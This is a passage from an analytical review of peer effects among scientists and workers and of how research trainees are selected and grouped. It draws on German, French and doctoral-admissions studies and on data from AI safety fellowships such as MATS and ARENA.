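If able colleagues raise each other's output, the same dismissals should have lowered the output of the scientists who kept their posts. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, tested this with records of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and found no effect from even the most eminent colleagues.

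*大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of the study, reproduces the main estimates. The table shows how many more papers a year a scientist published when colleagues averaged one more paper a year. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors, and the average outputs come from an earlier draft of the study, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009).

| Field | Effect on papers per year | 95% confidence interval | Average papers per year |
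|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | −0.054 | −0.12 to 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Chemistry | −0.010 | −0.04 to 0.02 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics | −0.022 | −0.07 to 0.03 | 0.33 |

Even at the top of the interval for physics, raising colleagues' average output from 0.5 to 1.5 papers a year would add less than 0.02 papers a year to a physicist's own output.

In the 2009 draft, Waldinger also looked for an effect among narrower groups of colleagues, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department, and again found none. Scientists under 50 were no more affected than older ones. The results were similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had no laboratories to take over, which suggests that scientists did not keep up their output by taking over dismissed colleagues' laboratories. The dismissals did not measurably change anyone's chance of promotion, so scientists probably did not keep up their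 output by working harder to win a vacant chair either.

Professors' quality could matter to students but not to colleagues because students depend more on their own department. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* gives this explanation, on the grounds that young researchers, unlike professors, do not yet have a professional network outside their university. Professors also have a duty to teach their students but not each other.

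The method may also have missed some learning between colleagues. A physicist who learned a technique from a colleague in 1930 still knew it after the colleague was dismissed in 1933, so the study could detect only the loss of help the colleague would have given after that.

### The loss of a collaborator

In the 2009 draft, Waldinger estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality lowered a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Most of these coauthors worked at other universities. Only recent collaborations mattered, since scientists who had last published with the dismissed coauthor in 1928 or earlier showed no loss.

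Scientists whose coauthors were dismissed published less, even after Waldinger excluded the papers they had written together. The expected drop in joint papers therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, and having fewer joint projects should have left them more time for other work. The coauthors had apparently helped each other with research that they did not publish together.

Studies of sudden deaths support the same conclusion. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, examined what happened to life scientists after a prominent collaborator died. An early draft found that their output fell by 5% to 10%, according to Waldinger, and fell more when the collaborator had been more prolific. Oettl later found that output fell only after the deaths of helpful scientists, judging helpfulness by how often other people thanked them in papers.

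The study of star deaths followed only coauthors, so it could not compare them with colleagues who had merely worked nearby. *Peer Effects in Academic Research* (Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, 2020) describes other studies that made this comparison. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used patent records and found that an inventor's death affected collaborators but not other co-workers. Borjas and Doran studied mathematicians who stayed behind when colleagues left the collapsing Soviet Union, distinguishing colleagues who worked on the same topics, those in the same department and those who had written papers together. Losing coauthors reduced a mathematician's output, while losing department colleagues had no detectable effect.

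Sharing a building therefore seems to do little for established scientists unless they also collaborate. But these collaborators had chosen each other, presumably because they worked well together, so scientists paired by a director might gain less.

### French economists placed by a contest

Bosquet and colleagues studied the arrival of new colleagues, which is closer to what a director arranges. Until 2015, most French economists who wanted to become full professors entered a national contest. A jury ranked the candidates, and the winners chose from the available posts in rank order, so the lowest-ranked had to take what was left. The universities could not refuse them.

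Bosquet and colleagues treated the arrival of the last ten winners in each contest as close to random. This seems reasonable, because those winners mainly chose posts near their previous university. Once the researchers allowed for distance, a department's strength in a candidate's own field made no detectable difference to the choice. The data cover 4,209 economists in 83 departments between 1990 and 2007. The researchers measured output as papers published per year over the following three years, with credit for each paper divided among its authors.

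The output of the department as a whole had no clear effect on how much each member published. When colleagues averaged one more paper a year, an economist published 0.055 more, with a standard error of 0.265. The 95% confidence interval, from about −0.46 to 0.57, is too wide to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

Colleagues in the same field did increase output. Bosquet et al. divided economics into 18 fields, such as labour and finance. Using the contest arrivals, they estimated that an economist published 0.30 more papers a year in a field for each additional paper that colleagues averaged in that field (range 0.07 to 0.54). A simple comparison that did not use the contest gave 0.69, or 0.41 when restricted to the observations behind the 0.30 estimate, so part of the apparent effect probably came from productive people choosing strong departments.

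One new colleague could not raise the average output of an economist's colleagues by anywhere near one paper a year, because these economists published only 0.28 papers a year each. Suppose a department has eleven economists in one field, and someone who publishes a paper every two years replaces someone who publishes nothing. Each of the ten remaining economists then has colleagues who publish 0.05 more papers a year on average, and so publishes about 0.015 more a year. Together, the ten publish 0.15 more papers a year, or about one extra paper every seven years.

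#### Who gained

Younger economists gained more than older ones. In the simple comparison, the effect was about half as large for someone 15 years older. This is consistent with the idea that people depend less on their department as their careers progress. However, most of these economists were well past their doctorates.

Men also gained more than women. The contest-based estimate was 0.44 for men (0.15 to 0.73) and −0.19 for women (−0.54 to 0.17). The researchers could not use the contest to separate the effects of male and female colleagues because too few women entered it, so the next table uses the simple comparison. It shows how many extra papers an economist published when male or female colleagues in the field averaged one more paper.

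| Colleagues | Effect on men | Effect on women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Men may have been less willing to help female colleagues, or women may have been more reluctant to ask men for help, but Bosquet and colleagues could not tell which. Putting people with the same specialty in one department did not ensure that they all benefited.

#### A new test of the whole-department result

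The finding that the whole department does not matter now looks less secure. If a few productive colleagues help but many crowd each other out, the two effects could average to zero, and a linear-in-means model would miss both. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (Comola, Comunello and Gupta, 2026) presents a test that can detect such patterns without assuming a particular shape.

Comola and colleagues applied a test for peer influence to the published version of the French study. They rejected the hypothesis of no influence in all six models, including the two in which the peer group was the whole department. The test does not show whether colleagues helped or harmed each other, or by how much. With up to 771,498 observations, it may also detect influences too small to matter. They tested the simple comparisons, not the estimates based on the contest, so part of the result could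 still be due to productive people choosing departments with productive colleagues.

The French results also differ from the German ones, which showed no effect even within a specialty. One possible reason is that the French study measured arrivals and the German one measured departures. A new colleague brings knowledge that others can still learn, while scientists who lose a colleague keep what that colleague already taught them. Economics in the 1990s may also have worked differently from physics in the 1930s.

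### Collaborators of collaborators

A collaborator may also pass on ideas from other people. Balzer and Benlahlou (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, studied this in cancer research, using all the field's publications and patents to map who had written papers or made inventions together. They measured each person's position with a version of *Katz–Bonacich centrality*, which counts direct collaborators and gives less weight to more distant ones. In its simplest form,

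centrality = 1 + d × (sum of the collaborators' centralities)

where d is the strength of influence between two collaborators. Suppose Ana and Chen have each worked with Ben but not with each other, and d is 0.2. Ben's centrality is then 1.52 and the other two have 1.30. If Chen starts working with a fourth person, Ana's centrality rises slightly too, because Chen's new contact is indirectly connected to her through Ben.

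Researchers with higher centrality produced more papers, and inventors with higher centrality produced more patents. Among people who did both, publishing more papers raised their patent output, but patenting more had no detectable effect on their scientific output.

Productive people attract collaborators, so collaboration and output could be correlated even if collaborators don't influence each other. To isolate the effect of collaborators, Balzer and Benlahlou predicted who would work together from characteristics such as belonging to the same institution, and used the predicted links in place of the real ones. But a good institution can raise its members' output in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from colleagues' sudden deaths or dismissals.

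### Learning from colleagues and competing with them

A good colleague can be both a teacher and a rival. Cornelissen, Dustmann and Schönberg (2025) separated the two roles in *Knowledge Spillovers, Competition, and Individual Careers*, a study of German workers forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*. Their subjects were young people who started work without an apprenticeship or degree, rather than scientists. They often worked beside people who had completed an apprenticeship of two or three years. They could learn from these trained colleagues but competed for promotion mainly with other untrained workers, because the trained and untrained followed different career paths.

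A simplified version of their model shows why the distinction matters. Let A be a newcomer's ability, R the ability of an untrained rival who is already there, and T the ability of a trained colleague. Then

newcomer's skill = A + u·R + v·T

rival's skill = R + v·T

Here u measures how much people learn from the rival, and v measures how much they learn from the trained colleague. The newcomer's pay rises with skill and with the chance of beating the rival to a promotion. If u is 0.2 and the rival's ability is one unit higher, the newcomer's skill rises by 0.2 but the rival's rises by 1, so the newcomer falls 0.8 further behind. A better-trained colleague teaches both equally, so the gap doesn't change.

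Cornelissen et al. compared people who had joined the same firm and occupation in different years, and so had different colleagues. They measured colleagues' quality from their wages. Average quality had no clear effect on newcomers' later careers, but the average hid opposite effects from trained and untrained colleagues. In complex jobs, trained colleagues who were 1 SD better raised a newcomer's earnings five years later by 3.7%. Better untrained colleagues lowered them by about 5%, according to a summary of the study, RFBerlin's *Coworkers and Careers*. The harm came mainly from untrained colleagues early in their own careers, and the benefit was larger when some of the trained colleagues were very experienced.

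The gains from trained colleagues lasted at least ten years and continued among people who changed employers. This suggests that the newcomers had learned something they could take with them, although good colleagues may also have helped them get better jobs. Cornelissen and colleagues used people's rank among their colleagues to separate learning from competition among university graduates, and found that both effects were much smaller. The percentages should therefore not be applied to doctoral students.

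Still, research trainees at the same stage often compete for the same few posts, much as pupils compete for rank-based rewards. Near-peers such as postdocs usually apply for different jobs, so they resemble the trained workers. A programme that wants trainees to help each other could also reward them for it. Comola and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu, Zhang and Wang in Chinese primary schools, which seated high and low achievers together for 20 weeks. Mixed seating alone did not raise test scores. When high achievers could win money and a certificate if their deskmate was among the most improved, low achievers' mathematics scores rose by about 0.24 SD and high achievers' scores hardly changed.

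### Why more papers need not mean more skill

Most of the studies of scientists measured publications, which colleagues can increase without teaching a person anything. Suppose a trainee can write one paper a year alone. A colleague joins and runs the statistical analyses for both, and the trainee now publishes two papers a year. If the trainee's output returns to one when the colleague leaves, the trainee learned nothing lasting. If it stays at two, the trainee has probably learned to do the analyses. A fall in output after a collaborator's death or dismissal is therefore evidence that the collaborator had been useful, but little evidence of whether the remaining scientist had become a better researcher.

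The French study offers a partial check, because it counted different kinds of papers separately. About half of the 0.30 extra papers had coauthors but none from the economist's own department. For solo papers, the effect was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.16. Bosquet et al. suggest that colleagues helped indirectly, for instance by commenting on drafts or making introductions. The evidence of a benefit is weak for solo papers, which are closer to a measure of what someone can do unaided, though even these may owe a lot to a colleague's comments.

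The results for the German mathematics students are better evidence of lasting learning, because the effects of their professors persisted for decades. But publishing a dissertation in a leading journal can lead to a good first job, which gives a person more time and better colleagues for later work. Feldon and colleagues scored doctoral students' independent work blind. None of these studies did that, so they cannot separate skill from such advantages.

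### Grouping by topic or by level

The evidence from working scientists supports grouping people by topic more than grouping them by level. The benefits came mainly from collaborators and, in France, from colleagues in the same field. Similarly, in the Harvard experiment, meeting led to joint grant applications only between people in the same clinical area.

The total gain can depend on whether partners share a topic, even when it cannot depend on how they are matched by level. Suppose two trainees work on topic A and two on topic B, with one of ability 1 and one of ability 3 on each topic. Each trainee gains 0.2 of their partner's ability if they share a topic and nothing otherwise. Pairing them by topic gives a total gain of 0.2 × (1 + 3 + 1 + 3) = 1.6. Pairing them by level, strong with strong and weak with weak, gives no gain because the partners work on different topics. Real trainees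 would probably learn something across topics, which would make the difference smaller.

Trainees grouped by topic may compete for the same result, though a director can reduce this by giving them different parts of the problem. They may also all miss a method that is common in another field. Small programmes have too few people to group by both topic and level. If forty trainees work on five topics, each topic has about eight people, and splitting those by level would leave groups of about four. Grouping by topic is easier than grouping by level, because a director can ask trainees what they want to work on but has to judge how good they are at research.

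## Whether research ability can be judged early enough to sort people

To tier forty trainees, a director has to rank them before seeing much of their research. This is easy for a taught course. In statistics, for example, a short test will show who has never fitted a regression, and the director needs to know little else. Sorting people into stronger and weaker research teams is harder, because the director has to predict how well they will do work that many of them have never tried.

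### What a weak measure does

Suppose an admission score has a correlation of 0.5 with trainees' later research performance, and a director uses the score to sort them into three equal tiers. The score explains 25% of the variance in performance, which is the square of the correlation.

If scores and later performance follow a joint normal distribution (two bell curves with a straight-line relationship), and the tiers don't change anyone's performance, then 45% of the people who finish in the top third would start outside the top tier, and 14% would start in the bottom one. About half of all trainees would start in the tier that matches their later performance, compared with a third under random assignment.

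| Correlation between score and later performance | Variance explained | Share of the true top third placed outside the top tier | Share of the true top third placed in the bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 54% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 34% | 7% |

A score that predicts performance weakly also leaves each tier nearly as varied as a mixed group. If the score predicted performance perfectly, the spread of performance within the top or bottom tier would be 0.53 SD, compared with 1 SD among all trainees. If the correlation between score and performance were 0.5, the spread would be 0.91 SD. Most of the predicted benefit in Amsterdam came from uniformity within groups, and such tiers would provide little of it.

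The schools in Kenya and the university in Amsterdam also sorted people by imperfect exam scores, so their results already include the effects of misplacing some people. But they used exams to predict success in later exams. A research programme has to predict research ability, which is less like a test, so it probably misplaces people more often.

### Predicting who does well in a doctorate

Doctoral admissions committees have had to judge research ability early in people's careers for decades. In the United States, many have relied on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test with quantitative, verbal and writing sections, and on separate subject tests in fields such as physics.

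Studies of single biomedical programmes have found the GRE of little use. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed 280 students who entered doctoral programmes at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They compared students who had published three or more first-author papers by July 2016 with those who had published fewer or none. GRE scores, undergraduate grades and months of earlier research experience were much the same in every group. Faculty interviewers' ratings did not distinguish the groups either.

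Referees' ratings did better. On a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average), students with three or more first-author papers averaged 1.60, while those who were only middle authors averaged 1.93 (p = 0.005). Given the spread of ratings, a randomly chosen student from the first group would have a better rating than one from the second about 71% of the time. But students with no papers averaged 1.82, which was not significantly different from the most productive group's average. Referees' ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but not enough to sort individuals reliably.

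Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) likewise found that GRE scores did not help predict which students at Vanderbilt University would complete the doctorate, how quickly they would finish, or how many first-author papers they would publish (*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*).

Reviews that pool many programmes are more favourable to the test. *The validity of the Graduate Record Examination for master's and doctoral programs* (2010) combined nearly 100 studies of about 10,000 students and found that scores predicted grades and faculty ratings at both levels. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) cites meta-analyses in which GRE scores also predicted research productivity and citations to some extent. One of these meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.5 between subject-test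 scores and faculty ratings, the same as in the three-tier example.

### Why a useful measure can look useless

Part of the disagreement comes from *range restriction*. A study of doctoral students includes only people whom a committee admitted partly for their scores. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it may only weakly predict who plays best.

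Low scorers who are admitted are also unusual, because committees usually have a reason for admitting someone with a poor test score, such as excellent research experience. These students therefore tend to have other strengths, which hide the effect of the score. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

To show how large these effects can be, Small simulated 100,000 applicants. Each had a test score and an amount of research experience, which were unrelated and equally important to later performance. A simulated committee that knew exactly how the two combined then admitted the best 23%. The table shows how well the test score predicted performance in each group.

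| Group | Correlation of test score with performance | Correlation of test score with experience |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Everyone admitted | 0.22 | −0.53 |
| Upper half of those admitted | 0.18 | −0.61 |
| Lower half of those admitted | 0.02 | −0.93 |

In the lower half, which might represent a less competitive programme, the test looks worthless, although it accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance among applicants. When Small's committee instead gave the test twice the weight of experience, the test's correlation with performance among admitted students fell to 0.03, while that of experience rose to 0.43. Relying too heavily on one measure can make it look useless and make a neglected measure look valuable. This may be part of the reason referees' ratings looked better than test scores in North Carolina.

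Range restriction is central to a dispute over whether typical admission criteria predict who completes a physics doctorate. Miller and colleagues argued in 2019 that these criteria, including the GRE, do not. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) replies that in Miller and colleagues' full sample, the quantitative GRE was the only measure available to admissions committees that predicted completion with a p-value below 0.01. *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches in physics"* (2023) adds that the Miller analysis and a related one mishandled range restriction, collider bias and missing data.

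But range restriction probably does not explain every null result. The North Carolina students' quantitative scores averaged at the 72nd percentile but still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentile points, compared with about 29 among all test-takers.

The argument also supports selective admission much more than tiering. For a committee choosing among all applicants, the relevant correlation is 0.50. A director tiering people already admitted has to work with 0.22, because admission has already used much of the score's information. At 0.22, about 58% of the true top third would start outside the top tier, not much better than the 67% expected by chance. Small's simulated committee could predict admitted students' performance better by combining both measures, with a correlation of 0.45, but only because it knew exactly how the measures combined.

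### Selection for an AI safety fellowship

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's selection analysis (10 May 2026) examines how well applications to the fellowship predicted later outcomes. It names no author and is hosted outside MATS's website, so its official status is unclear, but it uses application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider would be unlikely to have.

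About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the applications, then scored the remaining ones on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. For empirical research, the weights in the composite score were 50%, 35% and 15%. About 600 people advanced to a final stage, in which research streams, each led by one or more mentors, ranked the applicants they wanted. About 120 received offers.

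The composite score shows range restriction. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that the composite decided which applicants the streams could consider. Across the whole pool, in 82% of pairs of one applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher composite. Among those who reached the final stage, the figure was 68%. Chance would give 50%. Both figures measure agreement with the people choosing fellows, who could be wrong about how well someone would do.

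Mentors' ratings come closer to testing that. They were not yet available for summer 2026, so the analysis used three earlier cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* relates the ratings to features such as education, technical background and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and publication record. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looks separately at CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. In the table, the admission figure is the chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one.

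| Cohort | Variance in mentors' ratings explained by application features | Coding test and admission | Correlation of coding test with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 8% | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 34% | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 26% | 78% | +0.02 |

The analysis summarises the first column as less than 25%, although two of its three figures are higher. Even these figures are probably too high, because each comes from only 55 to 67 fellows. With so few people, three useless features would appear to explain about 5% of the variance in cohort 7.0 by chance, and seven would appear to explain about 11% in cohort 8.0 and 13% in cohort 9.0. The 8% is therefore barely distinguishable from chance. Even if the highest figure, 34%, is accurate, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.58, which would still put about 41% of the true top third outside the top tier.

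The analysis recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. That goes further than the evidence allows, because only admitted fellows have mentors' ratings and many of them were admitted partly for their coding scores. The results closely resemble Small's simulation of a committee that overvalues a test, which would justify giving the test less weight but not necessarily dropping it. The test may still be good at screening out people who cannot program. But there is fairly good evidence against using it to sort admitted fellows. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05.

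An outside test gave a similar result for the composite score. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly ran one of the streams, set applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 (−0.17 to 0.26) between the composite and the results of the 87 people who completed the task. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation among all applicants would probably be higher, according to the analysis.

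Earlier publications are a more promising guide. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used applications to predict which fellows would publish. In comparisons between a fellow who later published and one who did not, the one who published had the higher predicted chance 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to the predictions in the two most recent cohorts. But the analysis tested the predictions on the same people it had used to make them, which overstates their accuracy. Publication records are also least informative about beginners, who have not had a chance to publish.

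### What the mentors' ratings measure

Low figures for explained variance may be partly due to flaws in the ratings. Mentors scored fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow affects every score. Some fellows may also actually be good in all four areas.

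There were almost as many mentors as fellows, so a rating also depends on how generous the mentor is. Two equally good fellows could receive a 7 and an 8 because they had different mentors. If half of the variation in ratings came from differences in generosity, applications could explain at most the other half, and explaining 25% of the total would capture half of what was predictable. Applications might then be a better guide to research performance than the MATS figures suggest, but the analysis does not measure how reliable the ratings are.

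Other measures of success hardly agree with mentors' ratings, so they don't resolve the question. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers separately graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the programme. These grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, and almost no correlation with later publications. Judgements also differ in doctoral training. *Faculty mentors', graduate students', and performance-based assessments of students' research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) found that students and their mentors usually named different strengths and weaknesses in the students' research. If students and mentors disagree after months of working together, an application reviewer is unlikely to judge the students' abilities any better.

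### Revising the tiers and applying again

Advocates of tiering can reply that these mistakes matter less if the director revises the tiers often and people who miss a place can apply again. Reassessment does help. If the director averages two equally accurate assessments with unrelated errors, the correlation with later performance rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the share of the true top third outside the top tier falls from 45% to 38%. The improvement is smaller if the errors are related, as they probably would be with two coding tests.

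A trainee who changes tier six weeks into a twelve-week programme has spent half of it in the wrong group, and a low placement may have discouraged them. The tiers may also have changed people's performance by then. *Cumulative Advantage in Research Skills* cites several studies suggesting that students' initial ability and motivation affect how much mentoring they receive and how good it is. If the top tier gets the best mentors, its members will improve faster, and a second assessment will seem to confirm the original placements even if they were arbitrary.

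There is little direct evidence on movement between tiers. None of the tiering experiments in Kenya, Amsterdam or Cape Town tested a system that moved people as their work improved. An early ranking may go out of date, since blind-scored writing samples from biology doctoral students showed that some improved steadily while others did not.

In the MATS data, people who apply again tend to do better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Of these, 15.2% received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the final stage for empirical research, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. The paper describes the gap as narrowing at this stage. The ratio does fall (from 2.4 to 1.8), but the difference in percentage points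 grows slightly.

Returning applicants may have become better researchers or learned to write a stronger application, or people who nearly got in the first time may have been more likely to reapply. MATS did not record which cohort returning applicants had applied to before or how far they got, so the analysis cannot separate these explanations. A second chance clearly matters to some applicants, but it is unclear from the figures how many of them MATS misjudged the first time.

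MATS also has some information about applicants below its cut-off. Its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three routes that let them reach the final stage despite their composite scores. Comparing these applicants with those just above the cut-off is useful but not a clean test, because people who take such a route may have other strengths. A programme with several tiers could run a better test by assigning trainees near each boundary by lottery. If those placed in the upper tier did no better than those placed in the lower one, mistakes near the boundary would matter little.

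## How AI safety programmes group trainees, and what a fast-moving field changes

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Newcomers often train in short programmes that charities and AI companies run outside universities. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, counted more than 20 research fellowships in 2026 and expected them to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. The two organisations describe an established route for researchers: an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a bootcamp called ARENA, a part-time project through SPAR, a MATS fellowship and then a junior research post.

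AI safety programmes mostly group people by stage and topic. They seldom sort participants by level after admitting them, which is the arrangement the experiments in Kenya, Amsterdam and Cape Town tested.

### From open courses to paid extensions

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants do the reading, then discuss it in groups with about eight peers and an AI safety specialist. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022. Its staff look for promising participants and introduce them to employers and fellowships. Graduates also get priority for a follow-on course, *Technical AI Safety Project*, though other applicants can show equivalent knowledge.

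Bootcamps teach technical skills intensively. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps for about 20 people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. ARENA runs a five-week programme in London on building, examining and testing AI models. In its mid-2026 round, 571 people applied and 26 finished. ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, which is 5% or 6% of applicants.

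SPAR offers part-time remote projects that last about three months, and had more than 130 in spring 2026. Each mentor chooses their own trainees. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Keener or stronger people may have applied to more projects, but admission at this stage probably also depends on how many applications someone submits.

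AI safety fellowships are full-time, and fellows usually work on a research project with a mentor. MATS accepted about 5% of applicants for the 120 places in its Summer 2026 cohort. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship with about 25 fellows per cohort, typically admits 3% of applicants. LASR Labs puts participants in teams of three or four to write a paper in 13 weeks. Fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, work for four months on projects that its researchers propose.

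Some fellows then continue with further funding. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months and has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. Pivotal accepted about 90% in its last cohort.

| Stage | Share of applicants admitted | How people come to work together |
|---|---|---|
| Open course | Not published | Groups that fit participants' free hours |
| Bootcamp (ARENA) | 5–6% | Pairs based on daily feedback |
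| Part-time project (SPAR) | 13–33%, depending on number of applications | Mentors choose trainees |
| Selective fellowship | 3–5% | Shared topic, mentors' choices and fellows' preferences |
| Paid extension | 80–90% | Mostly continuing an existing project |

The route as a whole uses staged progression, and the bootcamps and fellowships also use selective admission. However, later stages are not consistently harder to enter. ARENA usually comes before MATS but admits about the same share of applicants, and the extensions turn few people away. Admission rates also depend on who applies, so they do not show how able the entrants are.

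Programmes occasionally sort their own trainees by level. In 2021, the organisers of a forerunner of BlueDot's course ranked its 168 participants by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning experience and career stage. They put people with similar backgrounds together in groups of about five. Their earlier reading group had mixed all levels, and newcomers had left because they lacked the background, while experienced members had learned little. Advocates of tiering would predict this problem, but the organisers had no comparison that could show whether sorting solved it.

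ARENA uses a milder form of sorting. Its first week, on the basics of neural networks, is optional, so participants choose whether to attend based on what they need to learn, and everyone comes together afterwards. Only two people skipped the first week in mid-2026.

### Where levels still mix

A programme can select strictly and still put its trainees near people at other career stages. ARENA, Pivotal and LASR Labs all use the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office they share with researchers and other organisations. ARENA's participants rated being there 9.4 out of 10. Many reported learning most about the wider field over lunch and dinner, and one found that shared meals made it easier to ask for help. Four said crowding made it harder to concentrate.

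The participants also vary. ARENA tells applicants that it has no single profile in mind because people from different backgrounds learn more together. In mid-2026, 12 of its 26 participants had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked in AI safety. Some knew one part of the curriculum well and had never studied another.

ARENA's participants write code in pairs, and an algorithm uses their daily feedback to match people who work well together. This may make the pairs more comfortable without helping anyone learn more. In Maastricht, weaker students preferred the discussions in sections with more high achievers but earned lower grades there. Participants at ARENA disagreed more about pair programming than about any other part of the programme, though many considered it the most valuable part.

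Much of the mixing at MATS is between fellows and more senior researchers or staff. Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week, and most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with plans and stalled projects and advises on careers and publication. One mentor in the *Autumn 2026* cohort expected the fellow to work closely with a postdoc or doctoral student from the mentor's own group, which is a form of cascading mentorship.

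MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so it should also have less of the competition for mentors' time that Xing and colleagues suspected in large research groups. Fellows have little reason to withhold help from each other to get an extension, since most who apply receive one. They may still compete for jobs afterwards.

Much of the field's written discussion is open to beginners too. Only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can open an account and comment.

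### What alumni surveys can show

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 (MATS, 2026). The analysis covers 106 of the 123 respondents. Alumni could name more than one way the programme had helped them.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
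| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common answer in the table, but the accompanying summary concludes that alumni name connections and validation more often. That would hold only if résumé, connections and references were counted as one category, with 75 mentions. But one person could have given all three answers, so those mentions may come from far fewer people.

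The survey's employment figures also look unreliable. They show that, of the 18 respondents from one cohort, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). Either the categories overlap or somebody coded the answers wrongly.

Alumni chose whether to answer, which can distort the results even if every answer is honest. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni and half of them learned a lot from their peers. If 60% of that half reply and only 20% of the others do, the survey gets 30 positive answers and 10 negative ones. Then 75% of respondents would report learning a lot from their peers, although only 50% of alumni did.

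MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, and Constellation reports over 80% for the first cohort of its Astra fellowship. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company. These figures don't show how much the programmes helped, because all three choose people who are likely to succeed and none compares its alumni with similar applicants who did not take part.

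Placement rates can be misleading evidence of a programme's effect. In ARENA's mid-2026 figures, six of the 26 participants finished with a confirmed full-time job in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the programme began. Two others had entered hiring processes as a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA, which is better evidence that the programme helped.

ARENA also asks participants to rate their own skill before and after the programme. Their average rating for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10. They probably learned a good deal in five weeks, but these ratings cannot separate the effect of peers from that of the teachers, the exercises or having time to study.

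Comparing cohorts would not solve this problem. ARENA participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 in early 2026 and 8.8 in the next round, in mid-2026. Both cohorts started with an average self-rating of 3.7 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but the earlier one finished at 7.0 and the later one at 6.4. The later cohort had more doctoral students, so peer effects might explain its lower ratings. Other possible explanations are its new teaching material, its 40-minute commute (the earlier cohort had lived near the office) and its bedrooms, which had no air conditioning during a heatwave.

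Randomly assigning trainees to cohorts, offices or working pairs would be more informative, but none of these programmes appears to have published a study that did so. The 2021 course used software to pair volunteers at random for weekly conversations, but nobody seems to have measured what they learned.

BlueDot could run such a study cheaply by randomly assigning people who are free at the same hours. Small groups would help, because the average ability of eight random peers varies by chance almost twice as much as that of a class of thirty.

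A fellowship would find this harder. A study needs about 390 people in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between tiered and mixed training, and more if members of a group influence each other. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If each had 120 fellows, enrolling enough people would take more than two years, so several fellowships would probably need to run the study together.

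### Selective entry or wide entry

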